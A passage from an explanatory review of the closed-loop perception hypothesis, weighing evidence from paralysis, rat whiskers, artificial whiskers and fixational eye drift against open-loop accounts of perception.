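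Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, describes recent attempts to make the idea precise. Thomas Buhrmann and colleagues distinguish the rules that physics imposes from the regularities that arise when an animal acts over time. If a ribbon ties a baby's arm to a mobile, physics determines how far a tug moves the mobile. The baby's rhythm of tugging is a habit that depends on both the baby and the ribbon.

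In the simplest mathematical version, a list of numbers stands for what the senses deliver, and each action is a matrix that turns one list into the next. Take three light sensors in a row and a bright spot on the left one, written (1, 0, 0). Turning the head one step to the left moves the spot to the middle, and the matrix for that turn gives

(1, 0, 0) → (0, 1, 0) → (0, 0, 1) → (0, 0, 0)

for three turns in succession. Turning back should bring the spot into view again, but no matrix can recover it from three zeros. The list therefore has to hold more than the sensors report at that moment. Pak also notes that this version lets only the agent's own actions change the senses. It therefore has no place yet for exafference, such as a moth landing on a finger, or for the disturbances on which Powers's theory depends.

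The experiments with prisms, kittens and mice support O'Regan and Noë less directly than people often claim, because they all concern learning. Movement might make learning to perceive easier, be necessary for that learning, or be part of perceiving itself. Even if movement is necessary for learning, it may not be part of perceiving, just as a child may need a teacher to learn to read although being taught is not part of reading.

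Better evidence about perception as it happens comes from Mark Wexler, who in 2003 showed people moving patterns whose depth could be seen in more than one way. The pattern at the eye was the same each time, but what people saw depended on whether they moved their own heads, an experimenter moved them, or they pushed themselves along in a wheelchair. The details of the movement command evidently affected what they saw. This supports the movement claim for ambiguous scenes, but an efference copy could explain it just as well, without any loop through the world. Ahissar and Assa reply that such copies are too crude to account for fine perception, because in vision their errors are about a hundred times the size of the smallest eye movements. That is a strong objection for fine detail, but Wexler's displays did not require such precision.

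### People who cannot move

People paralysed by drugs have reported that they could still see and hear, which is evidence against the view that perceiving is a kind of moving. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues inject him with about two and a half times the dose of a curare drug needed to stop his breathing, while they ventilated his lungs. He was completely paralysed, but afterwards he said that he had been conscious throughout and described what had happened around him.

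Losing movement may not matter much for hearing, since Ahissar and Assa say it is unclear whether hearing normally relies on moving the sense organ. Sight is harder for them to explain. They could answer that a paralysed eye still moves slightly, because the pulse and the ventilator jog the head, and that people nearby keep moving. Images that experimenters hold still on the retina do fade. But what a fully paralysed person sees still cannot change where their eyes go next, so the steering claim cannot be true of all perception. It might still be true of fine or prolonged perception, because these reports show that people saw, but not how well.

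Paralysis also leaves the commands intact. People who try to turn a paralysed eye often report that the whole scene shifts in the direction they tried to look, even though neither the eye nor the scene has moved. This follows from the first table. A command to look left produces a copy of +1, the signal from the eye is 0, and the remainder of −1 corresponds to a scene that has moved left.

In 1997 Iain Gilchrist, Valerie Brown and John Findlay described a 21-year-old woman who had been unable to move her eyes since birth, yet read and looked at pictures well. Her case is usually contrasted with paralysis. She scanned with quick head movements that resembled the jumps other people's eyes make. Her use of nearly the same pattern with different muscles suggests that scanning is very useful. But to see detail she would have needed to point the fovea at one thing after another even if perception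 were entirely open-loop. And because she did move, her case can't show what she would have seen without moving.

O'Regan and Noë can accept Smith's report, since he had spent a lifetime learning how movements change sensations and could still draw on that knowledge. But movement then matters only for how he came to perceive, a role the kitten and prism experiments had already shown. To show more than that, someone would have to find a person who had never moved any sense organ, and that person could not report what they saw.

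## The closed-loop perception hypothesis and the evidence from touch

Ahissar and Assa hold that movement is part of perceiving, not only of learning to perceive. In their closed-loop perception hypothesis (CLP), a person perceives a feature of an object when that feature joins a loop that moves one sense organ and receives its signals, and the loop begins to settle. When a finger feels the edge of a table, the loop includes the muscles, skin, nerves and brain and, while contact lasts, the edge itself.

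### How a loop settles on an object

Ahissar and Assa describe such a loop with three general equations:

s = f(m, u)

dn/dt = g(n, s)

dm/dt = h(m, n)

Here *m* stands for the movement of the sense organ, *s* for the sensory signals, *n* for the activity of the neurons between them and *u* for the surroundings. Each can be a single number or a list of numbers. The function *f* describes the physics that determines what the organ senses when it moves in a certain way against a certain object. The functions *g* and *h* give the rates at which neuronal activity and movement change. The sensory signals have no rate equation because they are assumed to respond at once.

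The general form leaves *f*, *g* and *h* open, so a made-up example helps. Suppose a finger presses to a depth *m* into an object of stiffness *u* and feels a force *s*. The neurons follow the force, and their activity makes the finger press less deeply:

s = um

dn/dt = s − n

dm/dt = 12 − m − n

The loop has settled when both rates are zero. Then n = s and m = 12 − n, which gives m = 12/(1 + u).

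| Stiffness u | Depth m | Force s | Neuronal activity n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The finger settles at the depth in the table, whatever depth it starts at. The settled state differs for each stiffness, so it could distinguish a soft object from a hard one.

This finger comes to rest, but a steady state can also be a movement that repeats, like the sweep of a whisker, or a chaotic one that never repeats exactly but stays within bounds. Ahissar and Assa call these states perceptual attractors. They think a loop approaches its attractor without ever reaching it, because new events keep disturbing it and because nothing new would be perceived in a perfectly steady state. Confidence grows as the loop gets closer, and the animal moves on when further contact would add little. To perceive a whole object, several loops have to settle together, though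 Ahissar and Assa leave open how this happens.

Ahissar and Assa identify the percept with the state of the whole loop because nobody has found a pattern of brain activity that occurs always and only when someone perceives a particular object. Even the response of a neuron selective for faces varies from one showing to the next. The movements of the sense organ vary too, so Ahissar and Assa conclude that only the relation between movement, sensation and brain activity stays the same.

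This argument is weaker than it looks. Ahissar told Kim that recording even a thousand cells gives a very small sample, and that this was partly why he began filming whiskers. If such a sample can't reveal a loop settling, it also can't show that the brain has no constant pattern.

### Three schemes and what they predict

Ahissar and Assa compare CLP with two open-loop schemes. In the sensory scheme, the brain uses only the sensory signals, so a force of 12 on the fingertip could come from an object of stiffness 2 pressed to a depth of 6 or one of stiffness 3 pressed to a depth of 4. In the motor-sensory scheme, the brain also uses the movement, dividing the force by the depth, which gives the correct stiffness each time. The finger has to move in this scheme, but what it feels does not change the movement during that act of perception, as it does in CLP.

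The motor-sensory scheme and CLP can both recover the stiffness, so the equations show how a loop could distinguish objects but not that perception needs one. Deciding between the schemes requires experiments, and the table lists the main predictions.

| Manipulation or observation | Sensory open loop | Motor-sensory open loop | CLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralyse the organ but keep the sensory flow | No loss | Worse perception | Worse perception |
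| Replace a lasting stimulus with flashes of the same total duration | No loss | Worse perception | Worse perception |
| Force the organ along a set path | No loss | No loss | Worse perception |
| Disrupt the nerve pathways from sensory to motor areas | No loss | No loss | Worse perception |
| The organ's path depends on what it has just sensed | Not predicted | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Movement settles into a different pattern for each feature | Not predicted | Not predicted | Predicted |
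| The way the movement settles predicts the timing and errors of reports | Not predicted | Not predicted | Predicted |

CLP also predicts that experimenters could create a virtual object by stimulating sensory neurons the way a real object would. If the imitation is good enough, the animal's movements should settle as though the object were there.

The journal *eLife* published its reviewers' comments with Ahissar and Assa's paper. One reviewer called the predictions in the first version "neither very strong nor very clear", and Ahissar and Assa rewrote them. Another pointed out that a particular movement could be the outward sign of a settled pattern inside the brain. That objection still applies to the last two rows of the table, because a movement that settles doesn't show where the percept is.

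### What one bent whisker can tell a rat

The strongest argument against the sensory scheme in touch is that a whisker's bend locates a post only together with the angle the whisker has turned through. Ahissar and Assa give the example of a curvature of about 0.02 per millimetre at the whisker's base, which matches a circle 5 centimetres in radius. A post 60 per cent of the way along the whisker can produce this curvature, and so can one 90 per cent of the way along at a different point in the sweep.

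*Active Spatial Perception in the Vibrissa Scanning Sensorimotor System* reports that rats with a single whisker could tell apart objects at different angles along the whisker's sweep. It concludes that the rats must have combined touch with movement to locate the objects.

But curvature is only one of the signals at the base of a whisker. Yang and Hartmann (2016), in *Whisking Kinematics Enables Object Localization in Head-Centered Coordinates*, simulated in three dimensions how a whisker bends as it sweeps against a vertical peg. For nearly all the whiskers, touch signals alone were enough to locate the peg relative to the head. This would be useful to a rat, since its whisker muscles contain very few receptors that could signal their position.

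Yang and Hartmann's result weakens the argument that the brain needs a separate report of the movement. The movement still matters, because a whisker rolls and changes height as it sweeps, and both help make the signals from each position unique. It is unclear whether rats use all this information. *Mechanics to pre-process information for the fine tuning of mechanoreceptors* cautions that researchers do not yet know exactly how forces spread inside the follicle, where the receptors are.

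Judging distance along the whisker may not require precise control of whisking either. Pammer (2013) found evidence that mice use the relative sizes of different forces at the whisker's base, a method that works without such control.

### Sensors that respond only to change

*Active Sensing Subserves Task-Level Control* (2026) gives a more general reason to move. The argument concerns sensors that adapt fully, so that they respond only while their input is changing. Let *x* be an animal's position, *v* its speed and s(x) the strength of the stimulus at each place. The sensor's output *y* is the rate at which the stimulus changes:

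y = γ(x)v

Here γ(x) is the steepness of the stimulus at *x*. If s(x) = x², the steepness is 2x. An animal moving at 1 cm/s gets an output of 6 at 3 cm and 10 at 5 cm, so it can work out where it is if it knows its speed. At rest, the output is zero in both places. *Active Sensing Subserves Task-Level Control* reports that no controller can hold such an animal steady at a fixed point, but a controller can keep it close by if it keeps moving.

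The model is based on the glass knifefish, which senses nearby objects with a weak electric field and swims back and forth to stay inside a moving refuge. In dim light, the fish has to rely mainly on its electric sense and adds larger movements to its tracking.

If a sense organ adapts fully, the settled state in CLP has to be a repeating movement or something more complicated, because the sensory signal would disappear at a standstill. But the argument does not show that sensation has to guide the sensing movements themselves. In one version of the model, feedback steers the animal towards its goal, the controller adds a preset back-and-forth movement regardless of what the animal senses, and together they keep the animal near its goal. Simulated fish that added such movements only when uncertain of their position could track better with less effort, so this timing was useful but not essential.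 The argument also applies less well to touch, because some receptors in the skin and whisker follicles keep firing under steady pressure.

### Whiskers that respond to what they touch

There is direct evidence that touch changes how whiskers move. In *Fast Feedback in Active Sensing*, Deutsch, Pietr and colleagues (2012) filmed rats with their heads fixed in place. A whisker sweeping forward through empty air usually speeds up and slows down once. In about a quarter of the sweeps that touched an object, the whisker sped up and slowed down a second time. This second push came on average about 18 milliseconds after contact and kept the whisker against the object for longer. Nearby whiskers on the same side that had touched nothing also made the second push, so it was not simply the whisker bouncing off the object.

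Sensation can therefore change movement within a single sweep. The single-whisker rats could search and decide within 150 milliseconds, or one to two sweeps. If touch can change a movement in 18 milliseconds, signals could travel around the fastest loops several times in that period. Ahissar told Kim that a rat typically needs no more than three or four cycles to settle, which could fit within that time.

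*Object detection through dynamic motor-sensory convergence* (2025) studied rats freely exploring objects in the dark under infrared light. The researchers plotted each contact by how the whisker moved and how much it bent. Over successive contacts, the points moved towards one line, where a small voluntary movement causes a large change in bend. The extra pushes helped the whisker reach this line within one sweep, and reaching it marked the end of the rat's approach.

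This is the closest match so far to the convergence that CLP predicts, and head-fixing cannot explain it. But the contacts converged on the same line for different objects. That makes sense if the rat is only detecting that something is there, but it does not show that different percepts have different settled states. The line is also where the whisker is most sensitive, so moving there could prepare a good signal for the brain to process afterwards, as Wiener thought that turning the eye prepares an image for recognition.

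### People with artificial whiskers

In *Motor-sensory convergence in object localization*, Horev, Saig and colleagues (2011) trained rats and people on similar tasks. The rats combined the timing of early touches with spatial information to line up their whiskers with the objects, and seemed to base their choices mainly on that alignment. The people also combined both kinds of information, but relied mainly on timing.

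Saig, Gordon and colleagues, in *Motor-sensory confluence in tactile perception* (2012), looked more closely at how people do this. According to Medical Xpress (2012), they attached a 30-centimetre elastic whisker to each index finger of a blindfolded person. Sensors at the base measured the whisker's position and the force on it. The person sat with one pole on each side, slightly in front, and had to say which was further back. The experimenters gradually reduced the distance between the poles until the person could no longer tell.

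On the first day, people could detect a difference of about 8 centimetres, and by the second day this had fallen to about 3. They swept both hands forward and noticed which whisker touched its pole first. They improved by moving their hands more slowly, which lengthened the time between touches, rather than by getting better at judging that time. Someone who needs a gap of a tenth of a second can detect a difference of 8 centimetres with hands moving at 80 cm/s, and a difference of 3 centimetres at 30 cm/s.

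The improvement between days is good evidence that perception depends on how people move, but a motor-sensory open loop could explain it just as well, because people could have decided on a slower sweep before they began. The changes within each trial are more relevant to CLP, because people adjusted their movements as they felt the poles, and the movements gradually approached steady values. Saig and colleagues modelled this with lower loops that keep the sensory coding constant and higher loops that keep new information arriving at a constant rate. In Powers's terms, the coding and the rate would both be controlled variables.

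### Convergence or repeated sampling?

Perception can also improve and then level off if the brain only collects several samples. Suppose each touch gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent. The majority answer is right about 78 per cent of the time after three touches, 84 per cent after five and 87 per cent after seven. Each extra touch improves accuracy by less, even though no touch affects the next movement.

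Yanfang Zuo and Mathew Diamond explain how rats identify textures in this way. Diamond's slides, hosted by LCCC, a control engineering centre in Lund, show a rat sweeping its whiskers over a surface, often several times, before it withdraws and chooses. According to TherapyToronto's *Study looks at how the brain makes a difficult decision*, each touch adds evidence for a smooth or a grooved texture, and the rat decides when the evidence for either reaches a boundary. On 20 per cent of trials, the evidence for the wrong texture reached the boundary first. The part of the cortex that receives touch signals represented each touch separately, and a later region combined them.

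Here the touches affect movement, since the rat stops whisking once it has enough evidence. But the percept depends on a total stored in the brain rather than on the state of a loop that includes the object. An *eLife* reviewer asked Ahissar and Assa whether convergence was a form of evidence accumulation. They replied by suggesting how the brain might calculate its confidence, and accepted that a similar boundary might determine when a loop stops.

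In *Coding of Object Location in the Vibrissal Thalamocortical System*, Yu, Horev and Ahissar artificially moved the whiskers of anaesthetised rats and recorded from cells in the thalamus and cortex. The amount of information about an object's position rose over four or five cycles, about as many as a waking rat needs, and then levelled off. This happened even though the experimenters, not touch, were steering the whiskers, and Ahissar and Assa list anaesthesia as one way of opening the loop. These rats were not reporting a percept, but the result shows that a plateau in brain activity is not a sign that the loop through the world has closed.

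Simpler models can also explain the behaviour of waking animals well. Cheung, Maire and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensorimotor Basis of Whisker-Guided Anteroposterior Object Localization in Head-Fixed Mice*, trained mice to locate a pole with one whisker, and the mice did so to within half a millimetre. They aimed their whisking at the places where a pole meant a reward, and changed it after a touch. Of six models, the simplest one that explained their choices well used only the number of touches and the midpoint of the whisking when they occurred. This supports the movement claim, since both numbers depend on where the mouse whisks, but the model works without a settled pattern.

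An animal's report can also depend on more than its current perception. Deutsch, Schneidman and Ahissar (2019), in *Generalization of Object Localization From Whiskers to Other Body Parts*, found that rats without whiskers could still locate objects with their trunks and ears, though less precisely, and that earlier trials influenced their choices. A rat could therefore perceive a pole correctly and still choose wrongly out of habit. Ahissar and Assa limit their hypothesis to how animals acquire information. That is reasonable, but it makes the prediction about reports harder to test, because a mismatch might come from either acquiring the information or reporting it.

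### Flashes, masks and sounds

A flash can end before signals have travelled once around the loop, yet people still recognise what they saw. One reviewer therefore doubted the hypothesis. Ahissar and Assa replied that a flash starts the settling process and gives partial information, enough to tell a car from a house but probably not to see the details. They pointed out that people can sort images into broad categories after seeing them for a few tens of milliseconds, whereas perceiving details usually takes hundreds. They knew of no systematic comparison between flashed and lasting images of complex scenes.

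The reply is fair about detail, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that perception in natural conditions requires at least one complete loop. Recognising a car from a flash is perception, even if it is incomplete. Calling it the first step of a loop does not mean the later steps happened. They could treat flashes as exceptions to natural conditions, but they themselves mention lightning at night as a natural case.

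Ahissar and Assa also appeal to backward masking, in which a second image (the mask) shown within tens of milliseconds of the first (the target) makes the first harder to perceive. They argue that this would be surprising if perception were a one-way process that the target had already started. The reviewers objected that the mask could also interrupt a one-way process if that process took time to add up its input. Ahissar and Assa answered that the usual one-way model, in which a fast signal from the mask catches up with a slow signal from the target, does not fit the data. They favour the explanation that the brain samples the stimulus repeatedly through re-entrant connections, which carry signals back to earlier stages of processing.

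Even if they are right about masking, it lends little support to CLP. Re-entrant connections can form loops entirely within the brain, and by their own definition a perceptual process with only such loops is still open. Masking would support CLP only if it depended on eye movements between the two images.

Hearing raises a similar difficulty, because people can hear without turning their heads. Ahissar and Assa replied that nobody has tested hearing while blocking the middle-ear muscles and the outer hair cells, both of which move and change how the inner ear responds. They added that sound is never stationary, so hearing may depend less on self-produced movement than sight and touch do. But if a changing stimulus can replace movement in hearing, it might do the same in touch. Gibson's biscuit-cutter experiment suggests that it partly does, since people identified a cutter's shape much more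 often when someone else turned it on their palm than when someone pressed it there.

### Has anyone settled the debate?

In March 2023 Ahissar told Kim that some people accepted closed-loop perception "but most are suspicious". He said most vision researchers held the open-loop view, while most touch researchers held the closed-loop one. He also said theory was ahead of experiment, and that his group still had more understanding or speculation than evidence.

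*Seeing perception via a closed-loop paradigm*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Commission's research results service, makes a much more confident claim. It reports that HOWPER, a project led by Ahissar's institute and funded by the European Research Council, resolved the debate by showing that mammals perceive through closed loops. It says the project confirmed this in human vision and touch and in rodent touch. The phrase "decisively resolving" comes from Ahissar himself, and the summary gives no experimental design or measurements that would let readers check the claim.

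The suspicion Ahissar described in 2023 is still reasonable for touch. Experiments have shown that whisker and finger movements change in response to touch, and that better movements can sharpen perception. But someone who favours a motor-sensory open loop can accept both findings and treat the changes in movement as a way of getting better samples. CLP predicts that a rat would perceive worse if touch could no longer change how its whiskers moved, even if the whiskers kept sweeping and their receptors kept working. An experiment that showed this would do more to persuade sceptics than further recordings of whiskers settling.

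## Small eye movements in vision

It is hard to let a rat's whisker keep sweeping while stopping touch from influencing its path. This problem is easier to avoid in vision, because a computer can move the picture instead of the eye. Moving the picture exactly with the eye stops the eye's movements from changing what falls on the retina, and moving it in other ways lets the experimenter decide what the retina receives.

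### Saccades, drifts and a fading image

People look at a scene in jumps called saccades, making about three or four a second. Saccades move the eye at 10 to 1,000 degrees a second. In the pauses between them, called fixations, the eye wanders at around 1 degree a second, though it seems still. This movement, called drift, covers distances best measured in arcminutes, or sixtieths of a degree. The full moon is about 30 arcminutes wide.

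People do not notice the drift of their own eyes. D'Angelo, Tiruveedhula and colleagues (2026) report in *A discontinuity in motion perception during fixational drift* that an image appears to move little or not at all when it slips across the retina in the direction drift would carry it, even if the experimenter exaggerates the slip. The visual system apparently treats such motion as reafference.

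Yet vision depends on the image moving across the retina. *The visual system does not operate like a camera* (Rucci, Ahissar and colleagues, 2025) recounts the discovery that an image held still on the retina tends to fade from view. Like other adapting sensors, cells in the retina respond mostly to change, so their responses die away if neither the eye nor the scene moves. People normally don't see the shadows of the eye's own blood vessels because the shadows always fall on the same part of the retina.

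Fading shows that vision needs the light on the retina to change, but as Rucci and colleagues point out, eye movements do not have to cause the change. A moving object or a flickering lamp also changes the light, although in everyday life most of the change comes from the observer's own movements. These include head movements, so even the woman described earlier who could not move her eyes would have had a moving image on her retina.

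### A display that follows the eye

To hold an image still on the retina, experimenters track the eye and move the picture with it. If the eye drifts 4 arcminutes to the right, the computer shifts the picture 4 arcminutes to the right. When the computer redraws the picture 240 times a second, an eye drifting at 45 arcminutes a second moves only about 0.2 arcminutes between redraws.

The computer can also put some motion back. In an experiment by Intoy and colleagues that Rucci and colleagues describe, it cancelled the eye's drift and then moved the picture along a path recorded earlier:

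motion on the retina = (1 − γ) × recorded drift

γ is the fraction of normal image motion that is removed, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. If the recorded drift covered 8 arcminutes, the image would move 4 arcminutes with γ at 0.5.

People judged which way a grating of fine stripes was tilted. The grating had 16 cycles per degree, so each stripe was just under 2 arcminutes wide. Everyone's performance varied with the amount of motion and closely followed the strength of the brightness changes that the motion produced.

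A simplified calculation shows why fine detail should benefit most. When a grating moves steadily across a receptor, the light there flickers at a rate equal to the grating's speed times its number of cycles per degree. A drift of 45 arcminutes (0.75 degrees) a second turns the fine grating into a flicker of 12 cycles a second, whereas a coarse grating of 1 cycle per degree would flicker less than once a second. Cells that respond to change will signal the fine grating much more strongly.

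Saccades move the image much further and can reveal coarser patterns. Li, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *What one sees depends on how far the eye has moved*, had people make a saccade of 1 or 6 degrees across two overlaid gratings and report which looked clearer. One cycle of the coarsest grating was 10 degrees wide, so a 1-degree saccade crossed only a tenth of a cycle and changed the brightness very little, while a 6-degree saccade crossed more than half a cycle. In nine people, the larger saccade raised sensitivity to this grating by an average of 37 per cent. The larger saccade made no difference to a grating of 2.5 cycles per degree, because even the small one crossed two and a half cycles.

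Li and colleagues then asked four people to keep their eyes on one spot while the display reproduced the image motion of earlier saccades. The larger motion helped in the same way. What people saw therefore depended on how the image moved across the retina, whether or not their own eye movements caused that motion.

### When drift helps and when it harms

Drift also makes it harder for the brain to average out the partly random firing of retinal cells, because averaging requires the same detail to stay on the same cells for a while. Nghiem, Witten and colleagues weigh this drawback against drift's benefit in *Fixational eye movements as active sensation for high visual acuity* (2025).

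Seventeen people judged which of four ways a letter E was facing, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The letters were 1.5 to 4 arcminutes tall, compared with 5 arcminutes on the 20/20 line of an eye chart. An optical system corrected the blur of each person's eye and recorded the letter's path across individual receptors.

Nghiem and colleagues also built a model of the retina in which the eye drifted in a random walk, so its typical distance from the starting point doubled only when the time quadrupled. The simulated cells sent their signals to an ideal decoder, which was given how strongly the eye tended to drift but not the path it had taken.

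After half a second of viewing, the model did worse with no drift, and with far more drift than any participant showed. People and the model were both nearly perfect with letters of 2.5 arcminutes or more, however much the eye drifted, and both did poorly near 1.5 arcminutes. Between those sizes, accuracy was higher when the eye drifted along a longer path. The zero-drift result comes from the model, because no participant's eye was ever still, but it agrees with earlier stabilisation experiments.

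Besides preventing fading, drift carries each letter across more cells and so gives the decoder more samples of it. When the researchers changed the simulated cells to respond to brightness itself, so that their responses no longer faded, moderate drift still improved the reading of small letters.

### Recognising part of a picture

Fine stripes and tiny letters test only a narrow part of vision. In *Oculo-retinal dynamics can explain the perception of minimal recognizable configurations* (2021), Gruber, Ullman and Ahissar used fragments of pictures that people can only just recognise, such as part of an eagle. Cropping or blurring such a fragment a little further usually makes it unrecognisable. Twenty people saw whole pictures, fragments and these further reduced fragments for three seconds each. They recognised all the whole pictures, 80 per cent of the fragments and 24 per cent of the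 reduced ones.

In a pilot test with five other people, the researchers held the fragments still on the retina, and recognition fell from 80 to 30 per cent. In a second pilot, five people looked at a cross in the middle of each fragment. Their eyes could still drift, but they could not scan the fragment with saccades, and they recognised only 32 per cent. The first group could not scan either, and this could account for nearly all of the fall. The first pilot is therefore not strong evidence for the role of drift.

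In the main analysis, the researchers looked for what distinguished successful attempts from failures. They combined each recorded eye path with the picture to calculate how retinal cells would have responded, then trained a computer program to tell from the calculated responses whether the person had recognised the picture. The program was right in about 80 per cent of cases when it used the fourth fixation, which came on average about 2.5 seconds into the trial. Neither eye speed alone nor the average retinal response predicted recognition better than chance, although the averages of both differed between successes and failures.

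The finding suggests that what matters is how the movement and the picture combine over time. But the calculated responses also contain information about the picture, and some pictures were much easier than others. If the training data included other people's attempts at the same picture, the program could have learned to identify the easy ones. That would not explain why the fourth fixation worked best, although choosing the best of several fixations tends to overstate the result. Many people may also have recognised the picture by 2.5 seconds and so begun to look at it differently.

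Even without these problems, the classifier would support only the claim that eye movement matters for recognition. It relates recognition to the images that the movement produced, but does not test whether those images guided the movement.

### The dispute over snapshots

In 2024 the neuroscientist Moshe Gur argued that drift serves no purpose in normal vision. In his view, the eye takes a new snapshot each time a saccade lands. Rucci and colleagues wrote a reply, and Gur answered them in *Seeing on the fly* (2025).

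Gur starts from recordings of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. When a saccade ends, the light on each part of the retina changes within a millisecond or two, much as it would in a flash. Cells in this area begin to respond 30 to 50 milliseconds later. Each cell responds to a particular place and pattern, so the set of active cells already forms a map of the image. A code that depended on drift would take longer. Gur estimates that it would also need a hundred times as many cells, though that figure depends on his assumption that the brain averages over groups of 25.

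Gur also argues that a normal fixation leaves hardly any time for drift. Many fixations last 200 milliseconds or less. The response to the eye's landing dominates the first 50 milliseconds, and the brain spends the last 100 preparing the next saccade, which leaves about 50 for drift. At the drift speed he gives, 10 arcminutes a second, the eye would move only half an arcminute in that time, too little to shift a detail from one cell's receptive field to the next.

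Rucci and colleagues reject nearly every number in this calculation. They put the eye's average drift speed at 40 to 50 arcminutes a second when a person examines fine detail with the head held still, and above 1 degree a second when the head is free. They see no reason for the brain to stop using the image while it prepares a saccade. People also pause for a second or more on the letters of an eye chart. At 45 arcminutes a second, the eye would travel more than 2 arcminutes even in Gur's 50 milliseconds, and over 20 arcminutes in half a second.

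Those figures measure the length of the path, but Gur replies that the relevant measure is the eye's distance from where it landed. Because drift keeps doubling back, the eye often stays within 10 arcminutes of that point for a second. The extra signals that drift produces would then come mostly from cells that were already active. But in Nghiem and colleagues' recordings, longer paths were associated with better reading of small letters, which weakens Gur's reply.

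Gur's best objection is that people in all the studies he reviews viewed the image for half a second or longer, so the studies do not show that drift helps in an ordinary fixation of a quarter of a second. The objection also applies to the recognition study. Gur wrongly says that its fixations lasted three seconds, which was the length of a whole trial. But its participants were only on their fourth fixation after 2.5 seconds, so they were still pausing much longer than usual.

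Gur accepts that drift in other circumstances is a separate matter, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Someone looking for a face in a crowd may get all they need each time their eyes land, while someone threading a needle pauses long enough to benefit from drift. Gur also complains that nobody has shown how the visual cortex would read a code based on drift. Nghiem and colleagues' ideal decoder only partly addresses this objection, because it shows that the information is present in the retina's signals but not how the cortex extracts it.

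People also recognise flashed pictures easily, which Gur takes as evidence for snapshots. Rucci and colleagues reply that a flash on a blank screen is unusually informative, because it presents coarse and fine detail at once, while a saccade favours some scales over others. Li and colleagues' later experiment supports them, because how well people saw the coarse grating depended on the length of the saccade. If landing worked just like a flash, the length would not have mattered. Gur could still argue that the light on each cell had changed less after the short saccade.

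Gur's account is close to what Ahissar and Assa call the sensory open-loop scheme. Rucci and colleagues' alternative doesn't require a closed loop either, even though Ahissar is a co-author. They write that drift would be useful even if the brain neither controlled nor monitored it.

They think the brain does both, and cite experiments, including one by Ahissar and others, in which internal signals about drift contributed to fine spatial judgements. These results count against Ahissar and Assa's argument that the brain's copies of its eye commands are too crude for fine vision.

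### Does the image steer the drift?

In *Closed loop motor-sensory dynamics in human vision* (2020), Gruber and Ahissar tested whether the image affects drift. Five people identified simple shapes, such as a triangle or a circle, in a large or a small size. Sometimes they saw the whole shape, and sometimes they saw only the part within a small window that moved with their gaze. They identified every whole shape correctly, but through the window they identified 94 per cent of the large shapes and 60 per cent of the small ones.

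The table gives the average drift speed after the first 50 milliseconds of a fixation, in degrees per second.

| View | Edge in view | No edge in view |
|---|---|---|
| Large shape, whole | 4.64 | 5.14 |
| Large shape, tunnel | 6.19 | 6.56 |
| Small shape, whole | 3.9 | 4.81 |
| Small shape, tunnel | 5.9 | 6.20 |

The eye drifted faster through the tunnel and slower when an edge was in view, and the effect of the edge was statistically reliable in three of the four conditions. In the tunnel conditions, the eye also took a more curved path around edges. Within each fixation, drift speed changed sharply at first and then settled at a level that differed between conditions. Gruber and Ahissar conclude that a closed loop controls drift.

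These speeds are several times the usual figure because the researchers left their recordings unfiltered to keep the fast movements that most excite the visual system. The measurements therefore include noise from the eye tracker, and a small change in that noise could look like a change in drift. Pupil size is one possible source of such a change, but it did not differ between viewing conditions.

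Another weakness of the comparison between tunnel and whole view is that people knew which view they had, so they could have adopted a faster drift in advance. The effect of edges is better evidence because it appeared within the same type of view. But people chose where to look, and anyone following an outline could often expect an edge.

Gruber and Ahissar also looked for controlled variables. When people looked through the tunnel, they made more saccades and their eyes drifted faster, so the distance covered in each fixation hardly changed. With made-up numbers, drifting for 300 milliseconds at 5 degrees a second covers 1.5 degrees, and so does drifting for 250 milliseconds at 6 degrees a second. But with small shapes, the speed stayed about the same and the distance grew. Gruber and Ahissar interpret this as a change of strategy. In terms of the test for the controlled variable, each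 quantity stayed stable under one disturbance and changed under the other. A loop could have switched from controlling one quantity to controlling the other, but that explanation came after the results and needs its own test.

### Drift that follows the task

Lin, Intoy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive influences on fixational eye movements*, separated the effect of what people see from the effect of what they expect. Six people knew before each block of trials whether they would have to tell E from F or H from N. The letters were faint and covered with visual noise, and a fifth of the trials contained only noise.

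E and F differ by one horizontal stroke, and the best way to make a horizontal stroke flicker on the retina is to move the eye up and down. For H and N, the crucial stroke is either horizontal or slanted, so an oblique movement is just as useful. The researchers therefore expected relatively more vertical drift in the E and F blocks. They found this on average, most clearly when no letter was shown. Knowledge of the task must have set the direction, because nothing in the display indicated which pair to expect.

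Lin and colleagues also tested directly for a closed loop. If the visible letter affected the drift, the eye should drift differently for an H than for an N within the same block, and likewise for E and F. No participant's drift differed in this way.

The test has limits because the letters were hard to see and two similar letters might affect drift in similar ways. The effect of the task was significantly weaker when a letter was present, which hints that the image had some influence. Gruber and Ahissar tested a bigger difference, between an edge and no edge, and measured the speed and curvature of drift, whereas Lin and colleagues concentrated on direction. Expectation could set the direction of drift while the image adjusts its speed.

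Changing the image without warning is the best way to test whether it affects drift. *Bayesian Dynamical Modeling of Fixational Eye Movements* cites experiments by Malevich, Khademi and their colleagues in which visual stimuli altered drift. A plan made beforehand can't easily explain a rapid response to a sudden stimulus, so these experiments are good evidence that the image in turn affects drift.

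Newer evidence from Romeo, Solé Puig and Supèr (2026), in *Two distinct modes of ocular drift observed during figure-ground perception*, is harder to interpret. Seventeen people watched a field of short lines and pressed a key if the lines in a central square were at a different angle. When a clearly visible square appeared, the periods in which both eyes drifted in the same direction shortened from about 112 to 45 milliseconds by the researchers' measure. Without a square, they lengthened slightly. The researchers suggest that a closed loop controls drift. But the decision or the key press could have changed the drift, because people pressed the key only when they saw a square, after about half a second, and the change in drift appeared 400 to 800 milliseconds after the image.

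### Drift while looking for fleas

Most of these experiments kept people's heads still. In *Active fixational control in a real-world grooming task*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) let seven people move freely while searching for small coloured balls in a box of crinkled brown paper and picking them out with tweezers. The balls represented fleas and the paper represented fur. The researchers tracked each person's eyes, head and tweezers, and worked out how the image moved on the retina.

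The image slowed during each fixation, and it moved much more slowly in the seconds before a person grasped a flea. Slower motion shifts the signal towards finer detail, which helps when closing tweezers on something small. The experiment shows that people regulate image motion in a natural task as well as when the head is held still. But someone about to grasp a flea probably steadies their head and hands in advance, so the slowing could be preparation for the grasp rather than a response to what the eye saw from moment to moment.

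### Replacing the eye's own path

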